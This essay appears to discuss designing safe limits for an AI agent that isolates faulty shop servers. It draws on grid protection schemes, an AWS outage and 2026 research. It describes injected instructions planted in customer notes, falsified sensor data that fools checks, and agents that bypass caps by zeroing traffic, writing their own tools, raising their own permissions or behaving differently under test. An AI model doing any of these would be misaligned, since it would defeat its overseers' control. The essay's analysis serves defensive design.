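| Size limit | Half the spare servers, up to 15, counted across all agents |
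| Arming condition | At least 16 servers are spare |
| Backup | Ordinary software stops all copying between servers once four connected servers are faulty |
| Actions that need a person | All other changes, including deletion, reconnection and changes to the agent's permissions |
| Events that require new approval | Any change to the rules, tools, instructions or model |

A policy engine outside the agent checks the trigger and keeps the count. The agent may still decline to isolate a server that meets the trigger, for instance if it finds that a planned update caused the errors.

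### Time available

The number of faulty servers doubles every minute, from one to 32 in five minutes, so the fault uses up the 30 spare servers just before the engineer answers. An agent that acts within 20 seconds would usually have only one server to isolate.

Answering an alert is also only the start of a repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business. A widely used database service became unreachable at 11:48 p.m., and engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the cause.

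The time test is less conclusive for servers than for a grid, because the shop can change its deadline more easily. Planners can relax some grid deadlines by building another power line, but that takes years. The shop could set its servers to copy records every three minutes. Only about three servers would then be faulty when the engineer answered, and the agent would not need to act alone. The shop could also have an engineer watch a screen all night, who might answer within a minute.

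Before the company treats the 60 seconds as fixed, it should estimate how badly outdated stock levels from slower copying would affect customers, and how much night staff would cost. Both may be good reasons to keep the 60 seconds.

### A measurable trigger

Errors alone would be a poor trigger, because an overloaded server also returns them. Isolating that server would move its work to other servers, which might then overload too, much as heavily loaded power lines tripped one after another in Ohio in 2003. The integrity check distinguishes corrupted data from heavy load by calculating whether a record has changed unexpectedly.

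Health checks can mislead even simple automation. During the AWS outage, new servers entered service before their network settings had reached them, so some checks failed although the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so automation kept removing capacity and returning it. This put more load on the checking system, which slowed down and triggered the removal of more capacity. Engineers restored the healthy equipment by switching off automatic removal.

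Hostile input is a bigger problem for an agent than for most relays. A relay measures current and voltage through its own instruments, so an attacker has to reach the equipment or its communications. An agent also reads logs and error messages, and outsiders can write text into some of them. A customer might write in a delivery note that servers 40 to 54 have a virus and need immediate isolation. The policy engine can keep the note from triggering isolation by ignoring text and allowing isolation only when measurements meet the trigger. The agent may still read the note and investigate.

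This protection fails if the attacker can also falsify the measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated requests to let solar plants send more power into a local grid. A safety check tested each request on a model of the grid, but the model relied partly on data from the solar plants, which an attacker had falsified. The check approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. A second design, which also used independent readings from customers' meters, approved 3.1 percent of them.

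The second design also rejected 22 percent of safe requests, all of them very close to the voltage limit. Attacks tailored to it got 20 percent of unsafe requests through, even after Xia had corrected one weakness. Xia chose requests near the limit to make the test difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday operation. But the results show that a check needs evidence the attacker cannot reach. In the shop, the integrity check should run on separate computers, and neither the agent nor the 300 servers should be able to change its reference values.

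### A known response

Grid engineers can use physics to calculate where power will flow after a generator disconnects. The shop has no equally reliable model of its software. Server 112 might run the only working copy of an undocumented payment program, so isolating it would stop all sales.

Agents can miss such effects even on a grid. *TwinGridShield* (2026) uses "action blindness" to describe an agent writing a correct command but overlooking its physical consequences, such as cutting part of the network off from the rest. Koch cites an older benchmark in which leading models predicted the results of actions on websites with less than 60 percent accuracy. Current models are much more capable, but a company would still have to measure how well they predict effects on its own servers.

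The shop has one advantage over a grid owner, because it can easily rehearse the real action. Engineers could isolate each of the 300 servers for a minute during quiet hours, which would take five hours in total, and put any that proved indispensable on a list of servers the agent may not touch. This would not test combinations of servers, and testing them all is impractical because there are more than 10²⁴ ways to choose 15 servers from 300. The policy engine can block the most obvious dangerous combinations by requiring that every program still has at least two working servers.

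Other designs try each repair on a copy of the system first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats an AI-generated repair as untrusted code, runs it in a simulated copy and estimates its blast radius (how far the damage could spread). *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that the effects of its agents' actions never spread further than predicted. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's own developers, who say only that "a small percentage" of attempts were automatically reversed.

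A trial on a copy could take too long when faults double every minute. A faster precaution, from Xia's design, is to apply part of a change and compare the effect with the prediction. The shop's agent could isolate one server, confirm that customers see fewer errors, and then isolate the others.

### Actions nobody listed

A line relay can do little more than order a breaker to open, whereas an agent with command-line access can do anything the commands allow, including writing new programs. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that this undermines the usual way of approving automation. Engineers can list in advance everything a fixed program will do, so approving the program also approves its behaviour. But an agent chooses its own steps, and no set of tests covers them all.

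The usual answer is to approve the action instead of the agent, and have the policy engine block everything else. This works well for a single command, but an agent may find another way to get the same result. Suppose the shop's agent has used all 15 isolations and finds a sixteenth faulty server. If it can also adjust how much traffic each server receives, it could take that server out of service by setting its traffic to zero, without using the isolation command.

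The agent could do this without a hostile motive, because the step helps with its task. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that bypasses the email tool its owner controls by writing its own program to send email. They also warn that restrictions can push agents to act in ways nobody anticipated.

A better limit applies to the effect of a command. The policy engine can count every server that stops receiving traffic, whichever command caused it, and the company can withhold the credentials for adjusting traffic. Even so, the limit covers only effects that someone thought to measure, and a relay's designer has far fewer effects to consider than an AI agent's designer does.

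### Harm from isolating healthy servers

For the inadvertent-operation test, suppose the integrity check breaks and the agent isolates only healthy servers. The table shows the busiest hour if each agent has its own limit of 15.

| Agents that reach their limit | Servers left | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 90% |
| One | 285 | 95% |
| Two | 270 | 100% |
| Three | 255 | 106% |

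If one agent is wrong about every server it takes offline, sales continue without interruption. Two such agents use up the reserve of 30 servers, and a third overloads the servers that remain. Each agent would pass the test on its own, so separate reviews would miss the danger. The agents therefore need a shared limit. Setting it at 15 instead of 30 leaves 15 spare servers for real faults.

Agents that share a limit can also exceed it by reading the count at the same time. Suppose two agents both read the count when 10 of the 15 allowed isolations are in use. Each finds room for five more and isolates five, which brings the total to 20. To prevent this, the policy engine has to check and update the count in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

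A similar timing error caused the AWS outage. Three copies of a program maintained the list of addresses for the database service. One copy checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into long delays, during which a second copy installed a newer list. The first copy relied on its outdated check and overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second copy's clean-up process then deleted the old list, leaving the service with no addresses until engineers repaired it by hand.

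AWS later said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. The shop's agents draw on a common reserve, so limiting each agent separately would not be enough.

Copies of one AI model may all misread the same fault, like relays that share a wrong setting. Telukunta and colleagues cite reviews that call this "monoculture risk", and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that a weakness in one model could affect every agent built on it. Neither source measures how often this happens.

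The shared limit protects the shop even if every copy makes the same mistake. Asking another copy for a second opinion protects it less. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* requires several model runs to agree on critical decisions, which helps with random errors but not with errors they all share. For this reason, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, writing about hospitals, call using AI to check AI a weak safeguard.

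### Harm from doing nothing

If the agent does nothing, 32 servers will be faulty by the time the engineer answers, two more than the shop can spare. The design therefore fails the failure-to-operate test unless it has an automatic backup.

An agent can fail to act in more ways than a relay can. A relay may have a broken part or a wrong setting. An agent may also investigate for too long, mistake a legitimate request for an attack, lose its connection to the company that runs the model, or depend on the servers that are failing. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

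The backup should therefore be ordinary software on separate equipment. In the example, it orders the servers to stop all copying between them. The order takes up to 60 seconds to reach every server, during which the number of faulty servers doubles once more. After that, the fault can no longer spread. Customers see outdated stock levels, but the shop stays open.

Starting the backup at eight faulty servers could exceed the shop's reserve. Only 16 servers would fail, but if the agent had already isolated 15 healthy ones by mistake, the shop would be without 31, one more than its reserve. Starting at four limits the faulty servers to eight and the total to 23. The backup must also detect faulty servers without relying on the integrity check, perhaps by sending test purchases. Otherwise, a broken check could disable both protections.

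The company could use this backup without the agent, but it would then stop stock updates across the whole shop even for small outbreaks that an agent could have contained by isolating a few servers. Whether the agent is worth the added complexity depends on how often the faults occur.

Someone also has to test the backup. The operations research professional association INFORMS (2026) warned about agents' emergency stops that are documented but that nobody has tried under realistic conditions.

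### Arming

The reserve changes from day to day. Let R be the number of spare servers. If the agent may isolate half of them and the backup may leave eight others faulty, the shop stays open only when

R/2 + 8 ≤ R

which means that R must be at least 16. If 10 servers are out for maintenance, R is 20 and the agent may isolate 10. If 20 are out, R is 10, so the policy engine disarms the agent. The backup still works, because the shop can lose eight servers. At night, when fewer customers are shopping, R may be far above 30, but the limit stays at 15 in case demand rises before anyone has reconnected the isolated servers.

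Disarming a grid scheme stops it from acting, but a disarmed agent keeps running and may look for another way to finish its task. The policy engine should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to isolate servers instead of just telling it to stop. The agent must also be unable to change the figure for R, or it could rearm itself by marking busy servers as spare.

### New approval after a change

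NERC does not require new approval for a RAS when a replacement part only does what the old one did. A model update, however, can change how an agent behaves even though its name, tools and written rules stay the same. The new model may interpret an alert differently or get around a limit in a way the old model never tried. The company should therefore treat every model update as a functional change.

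The World Economic Forum's guidance is less strict. It recommends a written authorization for each use of an agent. Under the guidance, a team must assess updates, including model replacements and changes to instructions, and decide whether they need new evidence and renewed approval. This saves effort on minor updates, but the team may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour has changed before testing it.

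After a model update, the shared limit and the backup still work as before. The main uncertainties are whether the new model still isolates faulty servers promptly and whether it can get around the limits, so the company has to test both.

A grid scheme could need 150 years of real operations to show 99 percent reliability. The shop could replay the same number of cases, 299 five-minute incidents, on 10 copies of its system in about two and a half hours. The evidence would be weaker, though, because the replays may not resemble the next real fault and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The World Economic Forum also tells testers to allow for deceptive behaviour.

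If another company runs the model, the shop needs a fixed version or advance notice of changes. Otherwise, the model could change overnight while the approval on file still described the old one.

### Why deletion and permission changes stay outside

Deleting a faulty server after isolating it fails the time test, because an isolated server can no longer spread the fault and the decision to delete it can wait for the engineer. Deletion also does much worse than isolation on the inadvertent-operation test. Someone can reverse 15 mistaken isolations by reconnecting the servers, but 15 mistaken deletions may erase orders that the shop has no other record of.

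A high chance of success does not make an action suitable for advance approval. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two repairs that might each have a 70 percent chance of working. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Repair | Spread of possible harm | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a database | 0.70 | 0.25 |
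| Clear a cache (a temporary store of copied data) | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Of these repairs, clearing the cache is a much better candidate for advance approval, because a mistake affects little and is easy to correct. A rule based only on the chance of success would treat the repairs alike.

Changes to the agent's own permissions are more dangerous than deletion, because every other test assumes that the limits stay where people set them. An agent that can raise its limit from 15 servers to 300 has no effective limit, and it might do so for an ordinary reason, such as needing to isolate a sixteenth faulty server. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, lists a similar hazard, in which an agent relaxes a constraint because it cannot otherwise solve a problem, and so exercises authority that nobody gave it.

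An agent should not be able to get around its limits by creating a helper with wider permissions. The World Economic Forum's rule is that an agent cannot delegate authority it does not hold. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a similar boundary in substation defence, where current practice typically lets a system block or reroute network traffic but requires human authorization to change a relay's logic or operate physical switches.

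### Slowing the agent or bounding it

Some researchers would keep AI agents away from fast decisions. *A-CPES* relies on predictable equipment for grid protection that works in milliseconds to seconds, and gives agents decisions that people already make over minutes to days. This keeps unpredictable software out of the fastest controls and leaves time for review. But *A-CPES* warns that the review can overload a person who has to absorb each result and act within a 15-minute cycle.

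In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Alrich opposes letting any AI agent control grid equipment. An agent that can disconnect a line might do so because it wrongly detects an emergency, and Alrich says the grid needs complete certainty that this will never happen. Existing protection does not meet that standard, since relays regularly disconnect healthy lines.

Alrich's other argument is stronger. Nobody can fully audit a large language model, and a fix for one error may not prevent a slightly different one. Limits outside the model reduce the possible harm, but where a relay already does the job in milliseconds, giving the decision to an agent still adds risk for little benefit. Alrich accepts agents that advise a human operator.

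The same reasoning applies to servers. If errors and a failed integrity check always justify isolating a server, the shop should use a simple program. An agent is useful only if it can recognize the exceptions quickly enough.

In the shop, holding every isolation for five minutes would let 32 servers fail. A shorter pause must still give someone time to intervene. Suppose the company wants the engineer to be able to stop a mistaken agent before its fifteenth isolation. The 14 gaps between the first isolation and the fifteenth must then total more than 300 seconds, so each must last more than about 21 seconds.

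At that pace, the agent could isolate just under three servers a minute. If the number of faulty servers doubles every minute, four of them initially produce about 2.8 new faults a minute, so the agent could not contain an outbreak of more than four. The pause would still protect the shop from some mistakes. Pauses of a few seconds would be too short for the engineer to intervene, but they would let the policy engine check the effect of each isolation before allowing the next.

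The company can decide for each action whether to slow the agent or bound it. Slowing the agent is better when waiting does little harm, as with deletion, reconnection and permanent repairs. A reviewer who has an hour can examine the data and ask a colleague, and nobody has to predict every case beforehand. Bounding the agent is better when waiting would do more harm than the worst the limits allow. Isolating a few servers meets that condition only if the company cannot easily slow the fault itself.

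### Whether only reversible actions qualify

INFORMS published a demanding test for agents that requires a company to be able to show that every action was "bounded, authorized, and reversible". The World Economic Forum similarly recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions. This is a sensible default because companies have little experience with agents and no reliable model of everything agents might do. The shop's envelope follows it closely.

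The reversibility test has to cover an action's consequences as well as the command itself. An engineer can reconnect a server in seconds, but customers who left during the outage may not return. Likewise, restoring power after load shedding does not recover the production a factory lost. An action therefore still needs a size limit even if the command can be reversed.

A strict ban on irreversible actions would also rule out some urgent ones. If someone steals a company laptop, an agent might have to erase the laptop's encryption keys before the thief can copy the data. The company could approve this in advance for cases where it has a separate backup and two independent signs of theft. It would first have to show that locking the laptop, which is reversible, would not be enough.

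### Whether fixed limits suit general agents

Fixed limits may be least suitable for the tasks where agents are most useful. The World Economic Forum recommends agents for tasks where people can define the goal but not the steps, and ordinary automation for tasks with fixed steps. An envelope requires people to list the permitted steps, so a narrow one could restrict a general agent to work that a cheaper script could do.

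The company can avoid much of this loss by separating investigation from action. The shop's agent may search logs, compare servers and form theories in any order, as long as it has read-only access and the data cannot leave the company. The envelope applies when the agent tries to change something. If a new kind of fault calls for a repair that nobody listed, the agent has to ask for approval. This slows it down in unfamiliar cases, where its diagnosis is also less certain.

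Limits can also change with experience. Telukunta and colleagues propose an error budget, the number of bad decisions a company will tolerate over a set period. In the shop, the agent might lose its authority to act alone for the rest of the month after two wrong isolations. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues propose a graded version in which breaching a threshold narrows the permitted actions, repeated breaches switch the system to a cautious policy, and the system needs human approval if risk stays high.

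Dai, Yan and colleagues tested a flexible rule for deciding when to ask a person. They introduced faults into a 41-part test system for selling train tickets and compared a fixed threshold with one that accounted for the fault's severity, confidence in the diagnosis and staff workload.

| Rule for asking a person | Decisions sent to a person | Repairs that failed or made things worse |
|---|---|---|
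| Fixed threshold | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive threshold | 36.5% | 11.2% |

The adaptive rule did better on both measures, though the difference in bad repairs was small. The system learned from simulated operator decisions, so results with real staff might differ. The rule also makes the system more likely to act alone when staff are busy. This saves them time, but staff are busiest during a major outage, when a wrong repair may do the most damage.

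Widening an agent's authority automatically is riskier than narrowing it. *A-CPES* points out that an agent earns autonomy under normal conditions but has to justify it under rare ones. A year of correct isolations on quiet days reveals little about how the agent will handle the first fault that affects 50 servers at once. The shop could let software lower the limit immediately after errors but require new tests and then a person's approval before raising it. This rule would sometimes hold a good agent to a tighter limit than necessary, so the agent would ask for approval more often.
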